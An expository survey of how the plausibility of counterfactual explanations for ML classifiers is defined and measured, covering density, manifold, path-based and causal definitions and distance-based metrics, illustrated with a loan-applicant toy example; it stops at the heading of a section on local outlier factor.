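# Plausibility of Counterfactual Explanations and How It Is Measured

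## Counterfactual explanations and why the nearest one can be unrealistic

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a predictive model would have had to differ for the model to give another, wanted prediction. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The altered input, here the same applicant with the higher income, is called the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave this example when it proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people affected. The approach was attractive partly because the bank could keep its model secret and the applicant didn't need to understand how the model worked.

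One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, list three for a person refused credit: going from five credit cards to three, cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings and a retirement account. The usual rule is to choose the nearest counterfactual, an idea Wachter et al. took from philosophy. On David Lewis's account, "if S were the case, Q would be" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S does. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, recalls that Lewis admitted this notion of closeness was the weak spot of his theory. Machine learning replaces it with a distance formula, which has the same weakness.

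### The search for the nearest counterfactual

Let x be the original input, f the model, y′ the wanted prediction and d a measure of distance between inputs. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is the loss, which measures the gap between the model's prediction for x′ and the outcome the applicant wants. The term d(x, x′) is the distance from her original input x, and the weight λ sets how heavily the gap counts relative to that distance. In practice, a program maximises over λ by solving for x′ with λ fixed, raising λ, and repeating until the prediction is close enough to the target.

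Suppose a model has a single feature, its score has to rise by 2, and each unit of change in the feature raises the score by 1. For a change of size δ the objective is λ(2 − δ)² + δ. With λ at 0.2 the best choice is δ = 0, because any change adds more to the distance term than it takes off the penalty for missing the target, so the search returns the original input. With λ at 1 it stops 0.5 short of the target, and with λ at 10 it stops 0.05 short. Some shortfall remains at every finite λ, so someone has to check that the result crosses the decision boundary. On a diabetes dataset, Wachter and colleagues asked for a risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they printed score 0.51. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, put a weight C on the distance instead, so a large C has the effect of a small λ.

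For the distance itself, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a value of feature k and that feature's median. The division makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute changes, which gives the L1 distance, also tends to leave most features alone. With a linear model it is easy to see why: the cheapest route puts the whole change into whichever feature moves the score furthest per unit of distance.

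The literature commonly judges counterfactuals by three properties. *Validity* is whether the model gives the wanted prediction for the counterfactual, *proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the original input, and *sparsity* is how few features it changes. Sparsity alone is a crude measure, since a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 each change one feature, as Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) point out in *NICE*. The paper *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package of that name, notes that sparse counterfactuals tend to be close to the original, but that a point close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, which makes validity harder to achieve.

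None of these terms depends on whether anybody like x′ exists.

### Where real cases lie

Brughmans and colleagues plot their loan applicant as a point on a chart, with age on one axis and income on the other. The chart is a *feature space*, which has a dimension for each feature and a point for each possible applicant. The model divides this space into approval and refusal regions, separated by the *decision boundary*. Their applicant is 39 and earns $32,000, which puts her in the refusal region, but a raise of $8,000 would move her across the boundary.

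Real applicants are spread unevenly across such a chart. The *data distribution* describes how often cases occur in each part of it. Applicants aged 39 with middling incomes are common, 19-year-olds with incomes of $400,000 are very rare, and there are no applicants aged 140.

When data have many features, nearly all of the feature space is empty. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with photographs of faces. Most possible images are meaningless noise, and recognisable faces make up a tiny subset. The *manifold hypothesis* generalises this observation. It holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, call the number of coordinates needed to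 describe a position on the surface its intrinsic dimension, and the number of features in the data the ambient dimension. They also warn that two points can be close in the surrounding space but far apart along the surface.

In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) point to physical constraints as a reason data behave like this. Pictures of one object may contain many pixels, but if only the lighting and camera position vary, a few numbers determine the whole picture. They cite a study of three-by-three-pixel image patches, which are points in nine dimensions but lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface.

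The manifold hypothesis is still a hypothesis. Fefferman and colleagues devised an algorithm to test it, but *Manifold learning* (2023) judges such tests of little practical use so far, because they require facts about the manifold, such as its dimension and volume, that are usually unknown. The physical argument is also weaker for a table of incomes and debts than for photographs. In work on counterfactuals, "data manifold" often means little more than the region near which real cases lie, and a counterfactual is *plausible* to the extent that it fits the distribution of those cases.

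Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, draw two paths from one refused point across the decision boundary. The shorter path ends outside the band where the training data lie, while the longer one stays within it. Both end points are valid, but an objective with only loss and distance terms favours the shorter path.

### What distance alone can produce

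Brughmans and colleagues give an applicant aged 140 as an example of an implausible counterfactual. A search that minimises unscaled L1 distance can produce this result. Suppose the decision boundary is linear, and the 39-year-old could get her loan either by earning $8,000 more or by being 101 years older. Because 101 is less than 8,000, the search leaves her income unchanged and returns an age of 140.

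Wachter and colleagues got unrealistic counterfactuals when they tested distance functions on law students' records. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the dataset codes race only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned absurd grade-point averages instead. One student's went from 3.7 to −1.6, and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so in raw units even an unrealistically large change in grades added little to the distance.

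Rescaling helped a lot. With the MAD-weighted L1 distance, the grade averages did not change, and the student with a 2.7 average needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. Race still took fractional values for most students until the researchers forced it to be a whole number. For the diabetes data, they also limited each variable to the range seen in training, which would rule out the 140-year-old.

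But a cap works on one feature at a time, and a case is often unrealistic because of how its features combine. Someone can be 22 or have 20 years in the same job, but not both. Verma and colleagues give the example of education. Getting a new degree takes time, so a counterfactual that adds one without raising the person's age describes a change nobody could make.

### Adversarial examples

With images, the same search tends to fail in a different way. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. In one case that Freiesleben reproduces, a few dots scattered around a handwritten 0 make the classifier label it a 5. The standard way to find such an input is to look for the smallest change that alters the classification, which is also how the search for a counterfactual works. Wachter and colleagues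 called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that the altered images fall slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as for it to be close.

Whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing is disputed. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. For example, "earn more" is an explanation, while a list of 400 changed pixel values is not. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds coincide, and bounds on how far apart their solutions can be otherwise. Freiesleben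 rejects the equivalence and gives a good counterexample. A classifier that is never wrong still has counterfactuals, since for any image of a digit there is a nearest image that it labels differently, but it has no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified.

The same search yields advice about loans but images that fool the model. Freiesleben attributes this difference mostly to how little of the input space the training images cover. Images of different classes lie far apart, yet the model must assign every point to one of a few classes. The nearest point with another label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in training, where the model's label is unreliable. Loan tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies between them, and changing only a few of them often leaves those dependencies intact. Models that use tables can still be fooled, as in his imagined case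 of an applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

A realism requirement would exclude all adversarial examples only if they were always unrealistic. Kuhl and colleagues take roughly that view, but the evidence is mixed. Freiesleben reviews rival accounts, one of which places adversarial examples just outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary. Another traces them to patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people do not use. If the second account is right, a model can be fooled by an input that closely resembles real cases. Freiesleben himself thinks the dangerous adversarial examples are often realistic inputs that were missing from the model's training data.

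### Two uses with different demands on realism

How much an unrealistic counterfactual matters depends on its use. Counterfactuals can be used to understand the model, by finding where its decision boundary runs near a given case, or to advise the person affected, which the literature calls *recourse*. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions a refused borrower might ask, which are what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have led them to that profile. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the same distinction in the case of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner who has applied for a loan to renovate his house.

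An odd counterfactual can still help people understand a model. In the law school experiment, the final counterfactuals for the two Black students reached an average prediction by raising their exam scores and changing their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's predictions for these students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues also defend treating features as independent when a person is checking her file for mistakes, since a clerk can mistype one field without changing the others. Realism still matters somewhat here, because a decision boundary in a region where no applicants fall reveals little about how the model treats actual applicants.

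If a counterfactual is meant as advice, the loan applicant must also be able to reach the recommended state. Changing one feature in the world may change others, so Karimi and colleagues argue that sound recommendations require a causal model of how the features affect each other. A realistic counterfactual can still be impossible to act on. In their example, a Middle Eastern doctoral student is refused a US visa for a conference, while students with similar records from other countries get theirs. A counterfactual with a different birthplace is realistic, but he cannot change where he was born. Conversely, steps a person could take can lead to a combination of features so rare that the model cannot classify it with confidence. The advice must also still work when the loan applicant reapplies, by which time the bank may have replaced its model.

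### A running example

In a toy example with two features, a lender has refused applicants at (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2), and has accepted applicants at (4,4), (5,4), (4,5) and (5,5). Its model accepts anyone whose two features sum to more than 5.5. The applicant at (1,1) asks for an explanation, and there are three valid candidate counterfactuals. P lies just past the boundary, Q is one of the real accepted cases, and R is far from all the data. Distances are measured in L1 without rescaling.

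| Candidate | Features | Sum | L1 distance from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3,3) | 6 | 4 |
| Q | (4,4) | 8 | 6 |
| R | (8,4) | 12 | 10 |

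## What it means for a counterfactual to be plausible

Most people who build counterfactual methods want counterfactuals to resemble real cases, but they define that resemblance in many ways. *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* (Asemota and Hooker, 2023) reports no agreement on how to measure it. The simplest definitions depend only on where the counterfactual x′ lies relative to the data. Others also depend on the original input x and how a person could get from x to x′.

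### Where the counterfactual lies

The weakest definition looks at one feature at a time. If the values of feature k in the data run from l_k to u_k, then x′ is plausible when

$$l_k \le x'_k \le u_k \quad \text{for every feature } k$$

In the running example both features run from 1 to 5, so the rule excludes R, at (8,4), and keeps P and Q. Karimi and colleagues call this requirement domain-consistency. They distinguish it from density-consistency and from consistency with a prototype (a typical member of a class). Range limits are still in use. *GradCFA* (2026) combines limits chosen by the user with a penalty for distance from the nearest real cases. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) calls a counterfactual plausible if its feature values are not outliers. As worded, this is barely stricter than a range limit, but the paper's numerical measure considers all the features together.

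A range check lets through the 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, since both values are ordinary. Pawelczyk and colleagues close this gap by requiring positive probability under the data distribution. Let p(x) be the density of that distribution, which is high where cases are common and zero where they never occur. The counterfactual is then

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) = y' \ \text{ and } \ p(\tilde{x}) > 0$$

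This search covers fewer points, so its result can never be closer to x than the unrestricted counterfactual. It can be more than twice as far away, although Pawelczyk and colleagues derive that it is always less than twice as far, given a perfect generative model of the data. Suppose applicants' scores run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11, and the model approves any score above 1.5. An applicant who scores 1 is 0.5 from the boundary but 9 from the nearest approved score that any applicant has.

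Nobody knows the true density, so plausibility has to be judged from an estimate. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump of probability on each known case and adds up the bumps. With bell-shaped Gaussian bumps, the estimate is above zero everywhere, so even the 140-year-old applicant counts as plausible. With flat square bumps, the result depends on their width. P, at (3,3), differs from the nearest accepted case by 1 on each feature, so its estimated density is zero if the squares reach 0.75 in each direction and positive if they reach 1.25.

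Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, set a minimum density δ instead. Their δ-plausible counterfactual is

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) = y' \ \text{ and } \ p(\tilde{x}, y') \ge \delta$$

where p(x̃, y′) is the joint density of an input and its true label. *CounterFlow* (2026), which generates altered images, adopts this definition but uses the density within the target class, the class the person wants to be in. In the running example, Gaussian bumps with a standard deviation of 1 on the four accepted cases give a density of 0.022 at P, 0.103 at Q and 0.0007 at R. A threshold of 0.05 leaves only Q, while 0.01 admits P as well.

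The definition gives no guidance on choosing δ, and the choice is difficult because density depends on the scale used for each feature. Recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds multiplies every density by 1,000, and taking the logarithm of income can reverse which of two applicants has the higher density. The joint density also depends on how common the outcome is, because it equals the share of cases in the target class times the density within that class. To meet the same δ, the density within the class must be ten times higher for an outcome that 5% of people get than for one that 50% get.

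Artelt and Hammer also prove that the definition can become independent of the model. If a classifier makes no errors, every sufficiently dense point of the target class already gets the wanted prediction, so the condition f(x̃) = y′ is redundant and all perfect classifiers have the same δ-plausible counterfactuals. A weaker version requires the classifier to be correct only on x and on the nearest dense point of the other class. Dropping the condition makes the search easier, but the resulting counterfactual describes the data and may reveal little about the model it is meant to explain.

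Density has a further problem if the data really lie on a thin surface. Points on a curve drawn across a sheet of paper cover no area, so no ordinary density over the sheet describes them. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, refer to the manifold directly. With ℳ for the manifold and f(x̃) for the predicted probability of approval, their closest data-manifold counterfactual is

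$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}} \; \|x - \tilde{x}\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) \ge 0.5$$

Requiring a counterfactual to lie on the data manifold ℳ is often no stricter than setting a density threshold, since a very unusual case can still lie on the manifold. Formally, ℳ here is the space over which the data have their density, so the definition is close to requiring positive probability.

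None of the conditions on the overall distribution takes account of which class the similar cases belong to. Suppose a more flexible model also accepts, by mistake, a small pocket of inputs around (1.5,1.5), in the middle of the refused applicants. That point is only 1 away from the applicant at (1,1), and it lies in a well-populated region, but nobody like it got a loan. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, exclude such points by requiring

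$$x' \sim p(x \mid y')$$

so that the counterfactual is a draw from the true distribution of the target class. Taken literally, the condition is hard to apply to a single point, because a rare case is as much a draw from a distribution as a common one. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, restate it as a probability of 1 − δ, for some small δ, that x′ belongs to the target-class distribution. Their loan example makes the aim clearer. An applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who repaid their loans, which is a stronger requirement than a profile the model approves.

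### How the counterfactual connects to the data and to the person

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, deal with mistaken pockets differently. They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path links it to a training case a that the model classifies correctly, without the prediction changing on the way:

$$\gamma(0) = a, \quad \gamma(1) = x', \quad f(\gamma(t)) = f(x') \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,1]$$

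A computer can't check every point on a path, so it approximates the path with a chain of sampled points, each less than a small distance ε from the next and all with the same prediction. The counterfactual at (1.5,1.5) fails because every path from it to an accepted applicant crosses a region where the model predicts refusal.

To measure how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues sampled inputs around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case of another class, and tried to chain each sampled counterfactual to some training case. The share of test cases with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby ranged from 29%, for a support vector classifier on Boston house prices, to 81%, for a random forest on criminal recidivism. Where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, three existing methods still returned justified ones between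 63% and 100% of the time.

Justification is a weak guarantee in other respects. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because its approval region is one connected piece. In the running example, the straight line from Q to R stays inside that region, so R is justified, and so is (8000,4). Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples tend to be justified.

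What matters to a refused applicant is whether a route leads from where she is now. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary, which may be hard unless he first gains skills. They measure a path γ from x to x′ by a length that grows where data are sparse:

$$\int_0^1 w\big(p(\gamma(t))\big)\,\|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt$$

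The function w falls as density rises; Poyiadzi and colleagues use the negative logarithm in their experiments. The algorithm links every pair of real cases within a distance ε of each other and weights each link by its length and the density at its midpoint. It then searches for the shortest chain from x to a real case that is in a dense enough region and that the model assigns to the wanted class with enough confidence. They illustrate this with two candidates, C and D, both in dense regions. They prefer D because, although C is nearer to the original, only D can be reached by a path through dense regions.

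In the running example, the accepted applicants are at least 5 away from the refused ones, so the algorithm finds no counterfactual, not even Q, when ε is less than 5. Poyiadzi and colleagues saw the same problem on artificial data, where strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser ones gave a good one, and still looser ones gave a bad one.

A single chain is also fragile, since a few noisy cases can bridge a gap. Domnich and Vicente (2024), in *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence*, therefore count many paths at once, by imagining a random walk that hops between neighbouring cases:

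$$D_t(x,x')^2 = \sum_z \frac{\big(p_t(x \mid z) - p_t(x' \mid z)\big)^2}{\phi_0(z)}$$

Here p_t(x | z) is the probability that a walk starting at z is at x after t steps, and φ₀(z) is the share of time a long walk spends at z. The distance is small when many short paths join x and x′.

A path through dense data may still be impossible for one person to follow, because neighbours in the graph are different people recorded at one moment. For example, a path can lead from a 50-year-old to a 35-year-old through people who are each a year younger than the last. Poyiadzi and colleagues let the user forbid such steps, and consider knowing which steps to forbid essential for a useful counterfactual.

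Asemota and Hooker replace paths between people with records of how the same people changed. If D_i is the change in person i's features between two dates, a proposed change x′ − x gets the score

$$L(x,x') = \min_{|I| = s} \; \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in I} \big\|(x' - x) - D_i\big\|$$

which is its average distance from the s most similar changes on record. They tested this on hospital patients whom a model expected to suffer acute respiratory failure, using measurements taken at admission and four hours later. A standard method produced ten counterfactuals for each patient. When it could alter any of the 1,350 features, 74% of the counterfactuals altered something that had not changed for any patient on record, and about half altered an immutable feature such as religion. Limiting changes to vital signs removed the implausible results, but the method then found counterfactuals for only 120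 of 229 patients.

They also built the score into a search on census income data. With a target of $50,000, none of the resulting counterfactuals changed immutable features, compared with 84% of those from a search for close and sparse counterfactuals. However, the histories were simulated, and the simulation never changed race or nationality, which largely explains this result. The share of valid counterfactuals also fell from 93% to 53%. A more basic limitation, which Asemota and Hooker acknowledge, is that people may not have made the recorded changes on purpose.

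Where no such histories exist, one can still model x and x′ as a pair. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, point out that the usual search treats the counterfactual as scattered around x without regard to the data. They assume instead that the two come jointly from a distribution in which each, taken alone, follows the data. For Gaussian data with mean μ and covariance Σ,

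$$p(x,x') = \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix}\mu\\ \mu\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix}\Sigma & \alpha\Sigma\\ \alpha\Sigma & \Sigma\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The parameter α sets how closely the counterfactual x′ follows the original x, from an unrelated person at α = 0 to x itself at α = 1. In between, x′ is centred on μ + α(x − μ), where μ is the average. If incomes average £30,000 and the applicant earns £10,000, α = 0.5 puts the centre at £20,000, before it shifts further to get the wanted prediction. This keeps counterfactuals near the data but moves an unusual applicant towards the average.

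Correlations don't show which feature affects which. *On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each feature as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background factor. Suppose savings equal half of income plus a background factor. Someone who earns £30,000 and has £20,000 saved must have a background factor of £5,000. If her income rises to £40,000 and the factor stays the same, her savings rise to £25,000. The states a person could reach through permitted changes of this kind form her counterfactual manifold. Backtracking instead keeps every equation unchanged and varies the background factors, so it searches the data manifold of the whole population.

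A person's counterfactual manifold has only as many dimensions as there are features she changes directly. If she changes income alone, it is a line, because her savings follow from her income. The population's manifold has as many dimensions as there are features in the data, and if the background factors are Gaussian and simply add to each equation, it fills the whole feature space. Every counterfactual then lies on it, so how implausible one is depends on its distance along the manifold, which the definition stretches more where density is lower. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stretch lengths on the counterfactual manifold in the same way. They used the same kind of census data, with a neural network as the classifier, and measured distance along a separately estimated data manifold. The average distance was 3.47 for standard causal recourse and 0.86 for one version of their search along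 counterfactual manifolds, while the straight-line distance rose only from 1.84 to 1.92. These gains depend on assumptions that are hard to check, including a known causal graph and no hidden common causes.

### Four hard cases

The definitions classify unusual counterfactuals differently. The first of four hypothetical cases is a 19-year-old with an income of $400,000, the only one in a lender's training data, who repaid her loan and whom the model correctly approves. The second is an input typical of people who defaulted, which the model approves by mistake. The third is the 22-year-old with 20 years in one job, and the fourth is a common, creditworthy profile that differs from the applicant's in birthplace. The table assumes that the true distribution is known.

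| Definition | Rare but real | Typical of the wrong class | Impossible combination | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature in range | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Positive probability | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Class density above δ | fails unless δ is tiny | fails | fails | passes |
| On the manifold | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Draw from the target class | depends on the reading | fails | fails | passes |
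| Justified | passes | fails if in an isolated pocket | can pass | passes |
| Dense path | fails if she is isolated | can pass | fails | fails if the user forbids the step |
| Joint sampling | improbable | can pass | improbable | fails if birthplace is fixed |
| Changes seen over time | fails unless others changed similarly | can pass | fails | fails |
| Causal manifold | far away | can pass | far away | fails if no permitted change leads there |

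The definitions conflict most sharply over the 19-year-old. Laugel and colleagues' definition accepts her because a correctly classified training case counts as its own justification, while a density threshold rejects her because she is unusual. Artelt and Hammer are inconsistent on this point, since they write that counterfactuals taken from the training data are sure to be plausible, yet an outlier in that data would fail their own threshold. Members of minorities may also look rare only because the lender has few records of people like them. Asemota and Hooker warn that if ethnicity is among the features, density will be higher around the majority, and members of minorities may get worse explanations.

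R shows the opposite conflict, since it is justified but lies far from all the data. A definition based on changes can also conflict with one based on end points. Asemota and Hooker's score depends only on the difference x′ − x, so a change that many people have made scores well even when it gives an unusual person values that nobody in the data has. An example is adding ten years to the age of someone who is 112.

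### Plausible, actionable and causally feasible

The fourth case, the profile with another birthplace, is plausible under every definition based only on where the counterfactual lies. That is not a defect if plausibility means fit to the distribution of real cases, because the profile does fit. But it lacks *actionability*, which concerns whether the person can change the features in question, and in the right direction. *Causal feasibility* is a further condition, which requires the changes to be consistent with how features affect one another.

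Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, keep the three apart formally. For an applicant x, let A(x) be the set of inputs that leave her immutable features alone and move the others only in allowed directions, and let C(x) be the set that satisfies the known causal constraints. A counterfactual is feasible if

$$x' \in A(x) \cap C(x)$$

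and plausibility, the fit to the distribution of favourable outcomes, is a separate matter.

The example of a degree gained without growing older shows why all three conditions are necessary. A 22-year-old graduate is an ordinary applicant, so the profile is plausible, and education can go up, so the change is actionable when each feature is checked alone. Only the causal condition rules out this counterfactual. Credit scores raise a different difficulty. Williams and colleagues class them as mutable but non-actionable, because a score changes only when something else does, such as a person's debts.

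Papers do not use these terms consistently. Poyiadzi and colleagues call a counterfactual feasible partly because the data around it are dense. Asemota and Hooker call a change of ethnicity implausible and use "achievable" only for what a particular person can manage. Karimi and colleagues treat an upper limit on age as part of plausibility, while *Counterfactual Training* treats it as part of actionability. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) divides feasibility into global constraints, which are causal and come from experts, and local ones, which come from the user. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) takes the causal view but acknowledges that feasibility is hard to quantify. A method described as producing "feasible" counterfactuals may therefore guarantee any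 of several properties.

Two proofs in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) show how much plausibility and actionability can differ. The first concerns a linear model that gives weight to some feature a person can raise or lower without limit. Everyone can then get approved, because a large enough change in that feature outweighs all the others. But the required change could be implausibly large, such as ten billion pounds in savings. In the second proof, a person has no recourse at all. Suppose three yes-or-no features that she can change are worth one point each, an immutable trait subtracts two points, and approval requires three. With the trait, her best possible score is 1. The data may still contain many approved people without the trait, who are plausible counterfactuals that she cannot reach.

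Even a counterfactual that meets all three conditions can be bad advice. Domnich and Vicente imagine a bank that tells a couple to raise the applicant's income and lower the co-applicant's. Past borrowers may well have had such incomes, and the couple could make the change, but no sensible adviser would recommend lowering the co-applicant's income.

In practice, few candidates meet all the requirements at once. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports an experiment on partly synthetic loan data, using a search based on the true causal model. When the researchers dropped the plausibility requirement, the search found valid recommendations for far more people, but the recommendations fitted the data poorly and took more effort to carry out. When people were willing to change two features instead of one, validity and plausibility both rose.

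## Measuring plausibility by distance to the training data

The definitions above depend on a density or manifold that nobody can observe, so many researchers measure how far a counterfactual lies from the training data. Some papers instead fit a model to the data. The benchmark *CEL* (2026) scores plausibility by log-likelihood, and *Fair Recourse for All* scores it by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Distance measures need no such model, but their results depend on the distance function, the cases used for comparison, and whether the measure takes class labels into account.

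### Distance to the nearest cases

The simplest measure is the average distance from the counterfactual x′ to its k nearest training cases, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎:

$$D_k(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|x' - x_{(i)}\|$$

A lower average distance to the training data indicates a more plausible counterfactual. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) uses this average as the measure of plausibility. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) calls it closeness and computes it in L1 distance with k = 5.

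In the running example with k = 2, P scores 2.5 because it lies at (3,3), 2 away from the accepted applicant at (4,4) and 3 away from the next nearest case. R, at (8,4), is 3 and 4 away from its two nearest cases, so it scores 3.5. Q is itself one of the accepted applicants. It scores 0.5 if it counts as its own neighbour and 1 if it doesn't.

This order depends on the units. Suppose the lender records the second feature in units a tenth of the size, which multiplies all its values by ten. P's score rises to 11.5, but R's stays at 3.5 because the two cases nearest to R have the same value for the second feature as R. R now looks far more plausible than P.

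Rescaling the features removes the arbitrary units but introduces other choices. Liedeker and colleagues rescale every continuous feature to run from −1 to 1, so a single extreme value can set the scale for everyone. If one applicant earns $400,000 and all the others earn between zero and $100,000, the rescaled differences between the others' incomes are a quarter of what they would be without her.

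Categorical features have no natural distance. Liedeker and colleagues use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category a case belongs to and a 0 for the others. Changing category alters two columns by 1 each, which adds 2 to the L1 distance, as much as moving a continuous feature across its entire range. Exchanging one job title for a near-synonym therefore counts the same as going from the youngest applicant to the oldest. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) describes a distance with an adjustable weight for each categorical feature, though its experiments use plain Euclidean distance. *CEL* combines Euclidean distance with a count of the categories that differ. Both papers introduce these distances to measure proximity, but the distances would also work for plausibility.

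Having many features causes a different problem. If the features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the L1 distance between two random cases has a standard deviation equal to half its average with 2 features. With 200 features, the standard deviation is only 5% of the average, so the nearest cases are not much nearer than the rest. One absurd value also adds little to the total distance. If ages from 18 to 90 span one unit, an age of 140 adds only about 0.7 to an applicant's distance from the oldest real applicant, while two ordinary applicants are on average 67 apart across 200 features. Real features depend on one another, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

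The formula also doesn't use the cases' classes. The flexible model described earlier mistakenly accepts a small pocket of inputs around (1.5,1.5), among the refused applicants. That point is 1 away from each of its nearest cases, so it scores 1, better than P, even though all of those cases were refused. By the triangle inequality, the scores of x and x′ can't differ by more than the distance between them. An adversarial image that differs from a real photograph by a few faint dots is therefore about as plausible as the photograph by this measure. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists versions that use only cases from the counterfactual's own class. With that restriction, (1.5,1.5) scores 5.5, and the scores of P and R don't change.

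Raw distances are hard to compare between datasets, so some researchers normalise them, but this can produce misleading rankings. One option in the DFKI catalogue is to compare the score with the distance between the original and the counterfactual. Dividing by that distance gives P a score of 2.5/4, or 0.63, and R a score of 3.5/10, or 0.35. R now ranks as more plausible than P, despite its worse raw score, because it is further from the original.

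*GradCFA* uses a different normalisation in the penalty that its search minimises. It subtracts the smallest of the k neighbour distances from each of them and divides by the gap between the smallest and the largest. As written, the formula discards how far the point is from its neighbours, which is what it should penalise. P's distances of 2 and 3 and R's distances of 3 and 4 both become 0 and 1, so both points score 0.5. With more than two neighbours, the score can vary, but only with the relative spacing of the distances. A point whose neighbours are 101, 102 and 104 away scores the same as one whose neighbours are 1, 2 and 4 away.

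### Average distance to the target class

Another measure, which its users call *implausibility*, averages over every training case in the target class. With X⁺ for that set of cases,

$$\mathrm{IP}(x', X^+) = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{z \in X^+}\|x' - z\|$$

Lower scores are again better. There is no k to choose, and the measure uses the class labels from the start. P scores 3, R scores 4 and the mistaken pocket scores 6. Altmeyer and colleagues use this measure with L1 distance. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) reports it for five datasets, and its scale varies widely between them. With one type of network, the paper's method averages 5.8 on breast cancer records and 28.2 on handwritten digits. An image has many more features over which distance can add up, so the higher average doesn't mean that the digits are less plausible, and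 scores are only comparable within a dataset.

A more serious problem is that the average distance is lowest in the middle of the class, even if no real cases lie there. One of the artificial datasets that Altmeyer and colleagues use consists of concentric circles. If the target class forms a ring of radius 1, the average straight-line distance from a point on the ring to the rest of the ring is 1.27, but the centre is exactly 1 away from every point on it. The centre therefore scores better than any real case, and when the target class is the outer circle, the centre lies inside the circle of the other class.

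The measure also gives real cases poor scores when they are rare. Suppose the lender has accepted a fifth applicant, at (10,4). Her average distance to the accepted applicants, counting herself, is 4.8. P now scores 4 and R scores 3.6, so both count as more plausible than this real applicant. The 19-year-old with an income of $400,000 would also score poorly for being rare.

### Local outlier factor

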